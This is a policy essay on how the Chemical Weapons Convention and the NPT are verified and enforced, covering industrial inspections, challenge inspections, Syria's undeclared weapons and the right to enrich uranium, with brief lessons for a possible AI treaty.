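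Enforcing the treaty also requires making small quantities of banned agents. Chemists identify a trace of an agent in a victim's blood most reliably by comparing it with a known sample. At the end of 2024, the OPCW had approved 30 laboratories in 25 countries to analyse samples from the environment and 18 to analyse samples from people's bodies.

The objection is that the same work preserves offensive knowledge. To test a mask realistically, a laboratory has to make the agent, keep it from breaking down and spread it as vapour or droplets, and an attacker would need all three skills. Preparing for agents that an enemy might invent is even more awkward, because the defenders may have to make them first. Foreign governments that see chemists producing nerve agent must guess at their intentions, and those that guess wrong may expand their own programmes. CBW Events wrote in 2019 that some parties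 to the convention believed others were "maintaining capabilities relating to the prohibited weapons" and had used those weapons.

The poisoning of Sergei Skripal offers evidence for both sides of this argument. Scientists at Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok within days, which they could hardly have done without years of defensive work on nerve agents. But Porton Down is only a few miles from Salisbury, where Skripal was poisoned, and Russian officials publicly suggested that the poison might have come from the laboratory. They offered no good evidence, but a laboratory that is publicly known to be allowed to make nerve agents is an easy target for such a claim.

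Part VI only partly answers the objection. It requires states to declare all protective production, however small, along with the methods, and it limits the size of the equipment. A government that wanted to move from testing masks to building an arsenal would need a much larger plant, and would have to fill munitions and train troops, which would give other governments some chance of noticing. The limits therefore give useful warning of large-scale war, because an army needs tonnes of agent. AI may have no unit as convenient as the tonne. The limits do little against assassination. The poison used in Salisbury fitted in a perfume bottle, and a laboratory could make that much without coming near any limit in Part VI.

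Without the exception, armies would have had to trust masks that nobody had tested against the actual agents, and some governments would probably have run the tests in secret. Allowing the work in the open was the better choice, even though inspectors who can measure a laboratory's stock of an agent cannot remove what its chemists have learned.

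## How ordinary chemical plants are declared and inspected

A government that wanted to make tonnes of nerve agent in secret might try a chemical factory, since it could not make that much unnoticed in a small defence laboratory. Thousands of plants make pesticides, medicines and dyes with equipment that could also make poison gas or its ingredients. The rules for declaring and inspecting these plants are in Parts VII, VIII and IX of the Verification Annex. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, publishes Part VII, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes the other two.

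### The thresholds

Part VII covers Schedule 2 and Part VIII covers Schedule 3. Part IX covers plants that make unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals", meaning individual carbon compounds such as aspirin. It sets a lower declaration threshold for compounds that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, mustard gas contains sulfur, and a factory that works with such compounds may already have equipment and staff suitable for making chemical weapons. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

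| What the site handles in a year | Declaration above | Inspection above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating drug (starred in Schedule 2, part A) | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2, part A | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Precursors in Schedule 2, part B, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
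| Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| An unscheduled organic compound with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes at one plant | 200 tonnes at one plant | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| All unscheduled discrete organic chemicals together | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The Schedule 2 rules apply to any site that makes, processes or consumes more than the stated amount, and for three years after it last did so. The other rules apply only to production, so a government does not have to declare a cosmetics factory that buys 500 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical.

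Less dangerous chemicals have higher thresholds, partly because a weaker poison does less harm per kilogram. About half a milligram of BZ can leave a person confused and hallucinating for days, so a kilogram holds roughly two million doses. An army would need tonnes of phosgene to use it as a weapon. The other reason is that less dangerous chemicals are traded more for ordinary purposes. Ordinary trade also kept phosgene off Schedule 1.

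The plants in Part IX don't fit this scale so well, because the worry there is the equipment. The UK government (2016) tells firms that "versatile production capabilities" are what make these plants relevant. A factory that makes only phosgene, in a continuous process, is hard to convert. A cheating government would much prefer one that makes a pesticide one month and a drug ingredient the next in the same vessels. Yet both get the same short visit, because the thresholds depend on last year's output. That is a poor guide to what the equipment could make next year, and a data centre would raise the same difficulty.

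### What governments report

For each Schedule 2 site, a government reports the owner, the address, the plant's capacity, the exact amounts handled and the purpose, including whether the chemical went to other firms or abroad. It reports past activity by the end of March and the coming year's plans at least 60 days before the year begins. Schedule 3 declarations give production only in ranges. One range runs from 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so a plant could increase its output eightfold without changing its entry.

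Governments also report national totals for imports and exports of scheduled chemicals. If France reports sending Brazil 50 tonnes of a chemical and Brazil reports receiving 30, OPCW staff write to both. Rautenbach and Kumar, two OPCW officials, explain in *Chemical Weapons Convention* that such mismatches are a long-standing problem with mostly mundane causes. Customs officers confuse units, traders treat mixtures differently, and shipments that leave in December and arrive in January are counted in different years. In 2008 the parties agreed on definitions of "import" and "export" to reduce false alarms, but a real diversion could still be mistaken for a clerical error.

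Many states file their declarations late. According to the OPCW, 90 states with something to declare had reported on their 2024 activities by the end of March 2026, but 21 of them had missed the deadline a year earlier. Kuwait's report was almost a year late. For 2025, 66 states with declarable activities filed on time. States are more punctual in giving advance notice of plans for Schedule 2 and 3 sites. Of the 41 states that filed for 2026, only Belgium and Türkiye were late, each by a few days.

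### A visit to a dye works

A factory that uses 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make textile dyes would exceed the 10-tonne threshold, so inspectors must visit within a year of its first declaration. On this initial visit, they assess the site's risk based on the toxicity of its chemicals, the amounts stored, the plant's capacity and how easily someone could convert it to make or load a weapon. This assessment helps determine how often they return, up to twice a year. The government and the OPCW normally then sign a facility agreement.

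OPCW staff choose sites for later inspections so that the dates are unpredictable. They notify the government at least 48 hours before the team reaches the factory. Officials meet the inspectors at an agreed airport and escort them to the site, where managers spend up to three hours explaining the layout, the work and the safety rules. The team then draws up its inspection plan.

The inspectors follow the thiodiglycol through the factory, from the delivery bay and storage tanks, along the feed pipes to the reaction vessels, and on to waste treatment. They view the reaction vessels only from the outside. They also check the factory's records. If it bought 43 tonnes, used 40 and added 1 to its stock, 2 tonnes are unaccounted for. That amount could make more than 2 tonnes of mustard gas, although a leak or a bookkeeping error is more likely, and the inspectors would ask for an explanation. Part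 VII also calls for sampling to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals, though in practice the OPCW takes samples on only some visits.

The team has 96 hours for the inspection unless the government agrees to more. Before leaving, it reviews its preliminary findings with officials, and within 10 days it writes a factual report. The Director-General receives the report, with any comments the government attaches, within 30 days of the inspection. He asks the government to clarify anything uncertain. If doubts remain, or the facts suggest a breach, he must inform the Executive Council.

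Inspections are much lighter at a phosgene factory or a pesticide plant. The plant gets five days' notice of a one-day visit, normally without a facility agreement. Inspectors may take samples, but they see the plant's records only if the government agrees that this would help. Part VIII, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, directs them to check that the site matches its declaration and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. It does not include the third aim that Part VII sets for Schedule 2 sites, which is to check that nobody has diverted the declared chemical to weapons. Inspectors at a phosgene factory are therefore mainly looking for Schedule 1 chemicals such as sarin, and they might not notice if some of the phosgene had been diverted to weapons.

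### The chance of a visit

The OPCW planned 200 inspections of permitted chemical work in each of 2024 and 2025, down from 241 a year before the pandemic. Eleven of the 2024 inspections were at Schedule 1 facilities, which left about 190 for industry. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection, so the average site is inspected about once every 26 years. Inspectors visit Schedule 2 sites more often than that and most other plants less often.

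At an inspection rate of 4 per cent a year, a plant that ran an illegal production line for five years would have about an 82 per cent chance (0.96^5) of avoiding inspection throughout. The real chance is a little lower because the OPCW weights its random selection by what it knows about each plant, but inspectors who did visit might still miss the illegal line. Routine inspection on this scale can make a government nervous about misusing its declared industry, but it is unlikely to catch most governments that try.

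A site's chance of inspection also depends on its country. The yearly limit on visits to a state's Schedule 3 and Part IX sites combined is three plus 5 per cent of the number of sites declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 20 sites can have at most four inspections a year, or one for every five sites. The limit reaches 20 at 340 sites, so in a country with 1,000 sites, inspectors can visit at most 2 per cent of them in a year. The cap spares large industries a heavy burden, but it means that the smallest share of sites can be inspected in the countries with the most places to hide something.

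### Keeping secrets from inspectors

Inspectors can learn trade secrets at a plant, such as the temperature of a reaction or the name of a supplier. They might also see military secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. To protect both, the treaty allows managed access, which lets a site shield its secrets as long as it still shows that it is complying.

Part X, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lists what a host may do under managed access. Staff may clear papers from desks, cover equipment with shrouds and log off computers. They may restrict sample analysis to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that it doesn't reveal what else a sample contains. If a complex has forty sensitive buildings, the host may ask the inspectors to pick a few at random, and in exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a room. The host must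 make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is innocent, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting inspectors look in from the doorway. Managed access applies in full to challenge inspections, and Part IX also gives hosts a right to use it in routine visits to the plants covered by that Part.

British officials tested these methods at their own government's secret sites. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) records the results, which John Walker of the Foreign Office described at a workshop in Washington. Walker's main lesson was that no building is too sensitive for some form of access, provided the host prepares carefully. He also advised hosts not to overdo the hospitality, because very helpful staff made inspectors suspect they were being led away from something. Brazil, India, Pakistan,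 South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had also held trial challenge inspections. These trials are decent evidence that managed access can protect secrets, but weaker evidence that it can expose a cheat, since the hosts had no illegal weapons to hide.

Other rules protect information after the inspectors leave the plant. An annex on confidentiality requires OPCW staff to sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave the organization, and a commission exists to settle disputes over leaks. Any party may ask for the list of declared Schedule 2 sites, which gives names, addresses and chemicals but leaves out each plant's capacity and the amounts it handled.

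### Why industry agreed

During the negotiations in Geneva, chemical companies worried about industrial espionage and the cost of paperwork. American firms also asked whether inspections without a warrant would violate the US Constitution. But the industry had strong reasons to cooperate. In the 1980s Iraq had made poison gas for its war against Iran with ingredients and equipment bought partly from Western firms, and the scandal hurt the whole industry. Governments were responding with export controls that differed from country to country. A single treaty offered more predictable rules, and firms that helped to write it could hope to make those rules acceptable to them.

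Trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the Convention's negotiators on thresholds, inspection methods and the protection of secrets. At a conference of governments and industry in Canberra in 1989, company representatives publicly backed a ban. Governments also held trial inspections at working chemical plants, which let managers find out what a visit would disrupt. The industry's help made the rules workable and is probably part of the reason they are so light for most plants.

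Chemical companies could support the chemical weapons ban without losing much business, since hardly any of them sold nerve agents. An AI company that aims to build superintelligence would give up its future product by supporting a ban on it, so its cooperation would be much harder to win.

### Trade as a reason to join

The treaty also gave companies a commercial reason to want their governments to join. Since 29 April 2000, parties may trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with other parties. The same rule applies to Schedule 1 chemicals. Rautenbach and Kumar note exceptions for some weak mixtures and for goods packed for retail sale. A party may still sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a country outside the treaty, but it must first obtain a certificate from that country's government. In the certificate, the government must list the chemicals, amounts, uses and users, and promise that the buyers will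 use the chemicals only for permitted purposes and not pass them on.

A dye maker in a country outside the treaty therefore cannot import thiodiglycol from any of the 193 parties. Fear of losing exports was one of the arguments that mattered in the American debate over joining. In 1997 the US chemical industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost its members as much as $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the treaty that year by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

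Rautenbach and Kumar say the trade limits have promoted membership, but they name no country that joined because of them. Egypt and Israel have put up with the limits for a quarter of a century without joining. Such pressure seems to work on governments that have little reason not to join. A government that believes its survival depends on keeping the option of chemical weapons will buy its chemicals elsewhere or make them itself.

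### The challenge inspection

A party that wants inspectors sent to an undeclared site must accuse another party and request a challenge inspection. Article IX sets out the procedure (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). The accuser is encouraged, but not required, to ask first for an explanation, which the accused must give within 10 days.

The request goes to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) to vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the treaty. The accuser and the accused may not take part in the decision, so if both have seats, nine other members can let the inspection go ahead by abstaining or staying away. If the treaty instead required a majority to approve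 each inspection, a suspected state's allies could block one by not voting.

The accused government learns of the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors land, and it can delay them once they arrive. It may propose a different boundary for the site, take up to 36 hours to bring the team there, and then argue about the boundary for another 72 hours. It must grant access to an undeclared site within 108 hours of the landing. Including the 12 hours' warning, a government that uses every delay has five days to clean up the site, the same notice that a pesticide plant gets of a routine visit.

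The government would, however, have to remove any evidence under observation. From 12 hours after the inspectors land, it must record all vehicles leaving the site. Once the inspectors reach the boundary, they film the exits, check departing lorries and sample air and soil from a strip around the outside. They may not search people or private cars, so someone could carry out a flask, although removing a stock of shells would be difficult. The team has 84 consecutive hours inside the site, with managed access throughout. The Council then considers the report and whether the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection. If it did, it may have to pay some of the costs.

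According to Tucker, no party had requested a challenge inspection by 2002. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still called the procedure "uncharted territory", and no request has become public since. Yet the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. In 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three suspected chemical weapons sites in Syria. Greengarden argues that they should have requested an inspection there.

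Tucker gives several reasons for the reluctance. An accuser has to explain its suspicions, which may expose a spy or an intercepted telephone line. It may also face a challenge in return at one of its own military sites. Inspectors are unlikely to find filled shells, and the most they can usually hope for is a pattern of inconsistencies. A report that they found nothing would help the accused even if it was guilty. There are also practical obstacles. The Washington workshop's invented case called for 30 inspectors, but only two airlines flew to the country and each had ten free seats a day. The OPCW had no separate budget for the trip, so it would have had to cancel routine inspections to pay for it.

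Defenders of challenge inspections say they work even when no one requests one, because a government considering a secret plant knows that inspectors could arrive within days and may decide not to build it. John Bolton, then the US official in charge of arms control, called the inspections a deterrent in January 2002 and said they might sometimes be the best way to settle a doubt. This defence is hard to test because nobody can count the secret plants that governments decided not to build.

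But if deterrence were the main reason no government has used its right to request an inspection, there would have been few serious accusations, and there have been many. Some of the officials and analysts Tucker cites warned in 2002 that the procedure would lose all credibility unless somebody used it soon. More than two decades later, a government planning to cheat has good grounds to think that its accusers will prefer speeches, sanctions or missiles. The right probably still deters some cheating, because a suspect cannot be sure that its accusers will never use it, but its long disuse looks more like a sign of weakness than of success.

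Routine inspections have avoided this problem because they don't require one government to accuse another. If an AI treaty's inspectors could visit undeclared data centres only after such an accusation, they might wait just as long for their first request.

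## Syria's incomplete chemical weapons declaration

Syria joined the CWC in 2013 to avoid American air strikes and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other governments and their contractors destroyed nearly all of them within three years, but Syrian forces kept using sarin. In May 2026, well over a year after Bashar al-Assad's government fell, inspectors found bombs and rockets that it had never declared.

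### What Syria declared

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The attack killed an estimated 1,400 people, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). The United States prepared to bomb Syria in response. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* reports that Syria then agreed to hand over its chemical weapons under pressure from Washington and Moscow. It joined the convention on 14 September. Two weeks later, the OPCW's Executive Council set a timetable for eliminating the whole programme by mid-2014, and the UN Security Council made that timetable binding in resolution 2118.

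Most of the 1,300 tonnes Syria declared were ingredients for chemical weapons. Syria kept its sarin as separate liquids, which crews mixed shortly before an attack, and its main stock of finished chemical agent was about 20 tonnes of mustard gas. It also declared 27 production facilities and more than 1,200 empty munitions.

Because nobody wanted to build a destruction plant in a war zone, Syria trucked most of the chemicals to the port of Latakia, partly in vehicles that Russia supplied, and Danish and Norwegian ships took them away. The United States, which paid most of the bill, neutralised the most dangerous ones aboard a converted cargo ship in the Mediterranean, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. The last shipment left Latakia on 23 June 2014. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all 27 declared production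 facilities and all the declared chemicals that left the country were destroyed.

### The declaration assessment team

The OPCW also had to find out whether Syria's list was complete. In 2014 it gave this job to a small group of specialists, the declaration assessment team. They compared the declaration with purchase and production records, the state of the declared sites, samples, and the recollections of people who had worked in the programme. They then raised the discrepancies with Syrian officials in rounds of talks in Damascus. If the officials could not explain a discrepancy, the team recorded it as an outstanding issue, which stayed open until Syria produced evidence or corrected its declaration.

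Samples provided evidence that was hard to dispute. In late 2014 and early 2015, for example, the team found traces linked to the nerve agents sarin and VX at a military research site where Syria had declared neither. Interviews and records raised questions about quantities. Syria said it had converted some 2,000 chemical bombs to ordinary explosives, but inspectors could not confirm what had become of them.

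Under Assad, Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times. In 2014 it added four facilities, one of them for making ricin, a poison from castor beans. Syria tended to admit things only after the team had found evidence of them, which looks more like a government trying to declare as little as it could than an honest one correcting bad records.

The team had unusual legal powers. Under the Council's 2013 decision, inspectors could visit at short notice any site that a party to the treaty named as part of the Syrian programme, without a request for a challenge inspection. But the team still needed Syria to issue visas, guarantee its safety and produce witnesses. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports that Syria refused one member a visa in 2021. The OPCW would not let Syria choose its experts, and the talks stopped for more than two and a half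 years. The 25th round did not take place until the autumn of 2023, according to a senior UN disarmament official's briefing to the Security Council, published by the United Nations.

Physical evidence disappeared as well. The OPCW had placed two gas cylinders from a chlorine attack in sealed containers and told Syria not to move them without written consent. Syria later reported that an air strike had destroyed them. Al-Bab points out that the strike hit a site 60 kilometres from where the cylinders were supposed to be.

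The team and its successor office have raised 26 issues since 2014 and had resolved seven by May 2026. CSIS's *Reviving Chemical Weapons Accountability in a Multipolar World* earlier counted 24 issues, 17 of them open, so the OPCW opened two more and closed none between the two counts. The 19 open issues involve what the OPCW calls "large quantities" of agents and munitions that may be undeclared or unverified.

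### The attacks that followed

The attacks were evidence that Assad had not declared everything. A joint OPCW-UN panel that worked from 2015 to 2017 blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. The OPCW still had samples of the sarin ingredient that Syria had declared in 2013. Chemists compared them with sarin from Khan Shaykhun and found the same impurities, which helped link the attack to the Syrian government.

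Russia vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate in November 2017. The following June, the parties to the CWC voted to let the OPCW name culprits itself. Its new investigators blamed the Syrian air force for two sarin attacks and one chlorine attack on Ltamenah in March 2017, and several other chlorine attacks, including the one that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. Russia called this work political, but the investigators also blamed the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack, which a body set on incriminating Assad probably would not have done.

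### What the treaty can do about a breach

The CWC has a few escalating penalties, mostly in Article XII. The Executive Council first asks the offending state to fix the problem by a deadline. If the state fails, the annual conference of all parties can suspend some of its rights. For conduct that could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the conference can recommend collective measures, such as limits on trade. The most serious cases go to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The OPCW cannot fine a state or expel it, and only the Security Council can order sanctions or force.

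| Date | Body | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Security Council | voted on sanctions over chlorine attacks | Russia and China vetoed them |
| July 2020 | Executive Council | gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, declare the sites behind the Ltamenah attacks and resolve all open issues | Syria did none of the three |
| April 2021 | Conference | suspended Syria's right to vote, sit on the Council or hold office | Syria remained a member with all its duties |
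| November 2023 | Conference | recommended that parties stop certain exports of chemicals and equipment to Syria | each government decided how to apply it |

Resolution 2118 had threatened Syria with sanctions or force if it broke its promises, but carrying out the threat required another Security Council vote, which Russia could veto. No member of the OPCW has a veto, so its members could act, but they took four years after the attacks on Ltamenah to suspend Syria's voting rights. Losing those rights probably mattered little to a government fighting for its survival. The United States acted outside the treaty, bombing Syria after the attacks on Khan Shaykhun and Douma.

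### What inspectors found after Assad

Assad's government fell in December 2024. Two months later, the OPCW's then head, Fernando Arias, took a nine-point plan to the new authorities in Damascus, according to UN Geneva (2025). The OPCW already had information suggesting that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 declared ones might have been involved in the programme. Its teams began visiting them in March 2025.

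At one site, inspectors took samples from rotting, buried barrels, which contained a chemical warfare agent. A second set of samples, in January 2026, revealed another agent. The inspectors may have come too late to a site near Aleppo, from which 75 undeclared cylinders vanished, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The team had to leave Syria on 17 March 2026, after the war between Iran and the United States and Israel made the region too dangerous.

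It returned in the spring and in May made the largest find so far. The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) lists more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, raw ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment, and hexamine, a stabiliser that Assad's forces used in their sarin. The bombs matched those dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets were the type fired at Ghouta, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. By June the new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, its ambassador said in the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

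Britain's representative said the find disproved Assad's claim to have had no active programme after 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. The find proves that Assad hid weapons, but old bombs in a store do not by themselves prove that anyone was still making new ones. Russia's delegate said the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and urged a careful check of the evidence.

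In June Syria amended its declaration again, adding a production facility, a newly discovered ingredient of nerve agents, some empty munitions and two stores for the recovered material. In August inspectors watched 42 aerial bombs being destroyed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that this was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014 (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026, automatic transcript). In November a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), a report by the Syrian state news agency.

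The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete all three measures first, and in late May the OPCW still counted none of them as complete. In November 2025, the parties had loosened that condition by letting the Council take progress into account, adding that this set no precedent. Restoring the rights was a sensible reward for a government that was cleaning up after its predecessor. Syria's declaration may never be complete in any case. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect it to be 100 per cent accurate, partly because of Israeli air strikes.

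### The money runs short

The work may now stall for lack of funds. In October, Koblentz (2026) warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. In September, the American delegate had told the Security Council that a voluntary trust fund covered the expected cost of the Syrian missions through 2027. But inspectors also depend on the OPCW's ordinary budget of €83 million a year. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that a quarter of that budget was missing by late November, largely because of unpaid American dues, and that the OPCW may have to pause destruction in Syria. *ОЗХО частично приостановит работу с 1 декабря из-за нехватки средств* (2026), by the Russian state outlet RT, quotes the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, announcing a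 partial suspension of work from 1 December.

A lack of money may therefore force the OPCW to stop searching just when a Syrian government is willing to give it access. For the previous decade, the OPCW had enough money, but the Syrian government did not cooperate.

### Declared and hidden weapons

In Syria, the OPCW was very good at checking what the government declared but poor at finding what it hid. Inspectors accounted for all 27 declared production facilities, but they recovered the hidden bombs only after the government had fallen and its successor helped them look. Nuclear inspectors have had similar trouble with undeclared sites. An AI treaty would probably begin with each country declaring its chips and data centres, and a country that left some out could pass every later inspection of the rest.

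The lesson is narrow, because the OPCW had good evidence within about a year that the declaration was incomplete, and it kept saying so for a decade. But it could not find the missing weapons or make Assad produce them. Syria was also an extreme case, because its government joined under threat, fought a civil war throughout and had a protector on the Security Council. A country with more to lose might have yielded to pressure.

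Defenders of the treaty reply, correctly, that Syria's declared arsenal was still destroyed, and this matters a great deal. Syria's share of the world's declared stockpile was small, but destroying it was unusually urgent. In 2014 and 2015 the Islamic State group overran much of the country and could have captured some of the chemicals had they still been there. Air strikes could not have removed 1,300 tonnes safely. After 2014 Syrian forces relied mostly on chlorine, a much weaker weapon than sarin, probably in part because they had little sarin left.

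The chemical stocks Assad kept were enough for the massacre at Khan Shaykhun. A government that gives up most of its nerve agent still loses most of its power to use it in a war, but one that deleted nine of its ten copies of a dangerous AI model could use the model almost as before.

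## Article IV of the NPT and the right to peaceful nuclear technology

Article IV of the NPT protects every party's right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty does not mention uranium enrichment or the reprocessing of used fuel, and governments have argued since the 1960s about whether the right covers them. Both processes make fuel for reactors but can also make the explosive material for a bomb.

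### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

The first American plan for controlling nuclear technology, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, would have barred every country from making its own enriched uranium or plutonium. The report drew on leading scientists from the wartime bomb project. It concluded that inspectors could never reliably keep enrichment and plutonium plants from military use, according to Sokolski and Squassoni (2025) in *Actually, the NPT doesn’t guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*. It proposed that an international authority own the plants instead, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms. In 1950, the American strategy paper NSC 68 considered a ban on making these materials in large quantities. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), the paper's drafters recognized that this would also end the peaceful uses that needed large amounts, and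 they doubted that the Soviet Union would accept it.

President Eisenhower tried sharing nuclear technology instead. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, he proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to a new agency, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. That agency became the IAEA, though it never became the large uranium bank he had described. The United States also signed cooperation agreements with dozens of countries and supplied many of them with research reactors. But Eisenhower attached a condition of "elementary prudence", and New Paradigms Forum's *The Promise and Responsibilities of Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* uses the phrase to argue against the spread of fuel-making technology today.

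By 1961 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and peaceful programmes were training people in other countries who could build them. That December the UN General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution calling for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Assembly later asked for a treaty "void of loop-holes", according to the lawyer Eldon Greenberg in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (ed. Sokolski, 2010). The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the talks in Geneva and wrote the drafts.

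### What each article gives and takes

| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| I | may not hand over nuclear explosives or help other states make them | no duty |
| II | no duty | may not make or receive nuclear explosives, or seek help in making them |
| III | may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without weapons only under safeguards | same export rule, and must accept safeguards on all their own peaceful nuclear material |
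| IV | keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and must help others to use it | same |
| V | must share any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions cheaply | may receive the benefits but not the devices |
| VI | must negotiate in good faith on disarmament | same |

The NPT has no equivalent of the CWC's allowance for small quantities for research. A state without nuclear weapons may not build one nuclear device to study it. But the NPT sets no limit on how much bomb-usable material such a state may hold under safeguards. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, and a bomb needs only a few kilograms.

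Under Article IV, nothing in the treaty affects the parties' "inalienable right" to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" (UNODA). The treaty therefore recognises a right that states already had, as Goodman (2026) points out in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*. Parties hold this right "without discrimination", but must exercise it "in conformity with Articles I and II", which ban spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. Article IV does not list Article III as a condition, but the parties' 2000 review conference added it in its final document.

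The second paragraph commits parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. States "in a position to do so" must also help develop peaceful uses, taking the needs of poorer regions into account. The word "possible" leaves suppliers much discretion.

### Whether the right covers making fuel

Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Most power reactors need uranium that is roughly 4 per cent uranium-235. An enrichment plant that lost no uranium-235 would reach that level by removing about 825 of the other atoms, leaving 175. To reach the 90 per cent suitable for a bomb, it would have to remove only about 167 more. Reprocessing raises the same worry because it separates plutonium from used fuel, and that plutonium can go into new fuel or a weapon.

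Iran makes the broadest claim. In April 2026 its ambassador, Reza Najafi, asserted an "inherent right to a full national nuclear fuel cycle" (*Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi*, 2026). Goodman, who spent 30 years on nuclear policy at the US State Department, finds no explicit right to any particular technology, but thinks the treaty generally permits enrichment and reprocessing if a state does not use them for weapons.

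The treaty's text supports this permissive reading well. Article II bans making nuclear explosives, and enriched uranium in a fuel store is not a nuclear explosive. Article III requires that inspections not hamper trade in equipment for the "processing, use or production of nuclear material for peaceful purposes". That requirement would be odd if only the weapon states could lawfully produce nuclear material.

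In 1968 William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told the Senate that enriching uranium for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II as long as safeguards applied. American negotiators had told other governments the same thing. Goodman treats these statements as authoritative because the United States co-wrote the treaty. Since then, the United States has accepted nuclear fuel production in Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil and Argentina.

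Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, and several contributors to his 2010 volume defend a restrictive reading based on the condition of conformity. Article I forbids the weapon states "in any way to assist" others in making a bomb, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1979 that supplying material that could be used in a bomb within days or hours would be such assistance. Robert Zarate adds that Article III exists to prevent diversion to weapons. He concludes that the right does not protect an activity if inspectors cannot detect a diversion early enough for anyone to stop it. He also notes that the preamble promises the "benefits" of nuclear technology, which a country can receive by buying fuel from abroad.

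Those who read Article IV narrowly also cite the negotiations in Geneva. In 1966 the Swedish delegate, Alva Myrdal, described the path to a bomb as a ladder with many rungs and warned that banning only the last step would come too late. A month later Burma's delegate called the production of fissionable material the essential dividing line. The negotiators later rejected a Mexican amendment that would have created a duty to supply technology, and a Spanish one that would have named "the entire technology of reactors and fuels". Greenberg also reads Foster more cautiously. Foster said only that enrichment was not automatically a violation, and added that safeguards alone would not settle whether an activity was lawful. The activity's purpose also mattered, so a plant with no plausible economic use could count as evidence of a weapons programme.

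Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Zarate's own notes date the Swedish, British and Burmese remarks to between 1962 and 1966, although Sokolski's *Getting Iran's right to enrich wrong* presents them as the explanation for rejecting amendments in 1967. In those remarks, the delegates were urging a tighter treaty than the one they got. The rejection of the amendments shows that no government has to sell another an enrichment plant, but not that building one is illegal. Christopher Ford, who argues for the restrictive reading in the 2010 volume, concedes that the text does not rule out the permissive one.

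The permissive reading is therefore the better interpretation of what the treaty lets a state build for itself, within the limits Foster described. The restrictive reading is right about what other states owe it, and also has the better argument about safety. Sokolski and Squassoni estimate that any country making nuclear fuel could produce bombs within weeks or months. A tiered ban that allows work this close to what it prohibits leaves other governments very little time to respond to a breakout.

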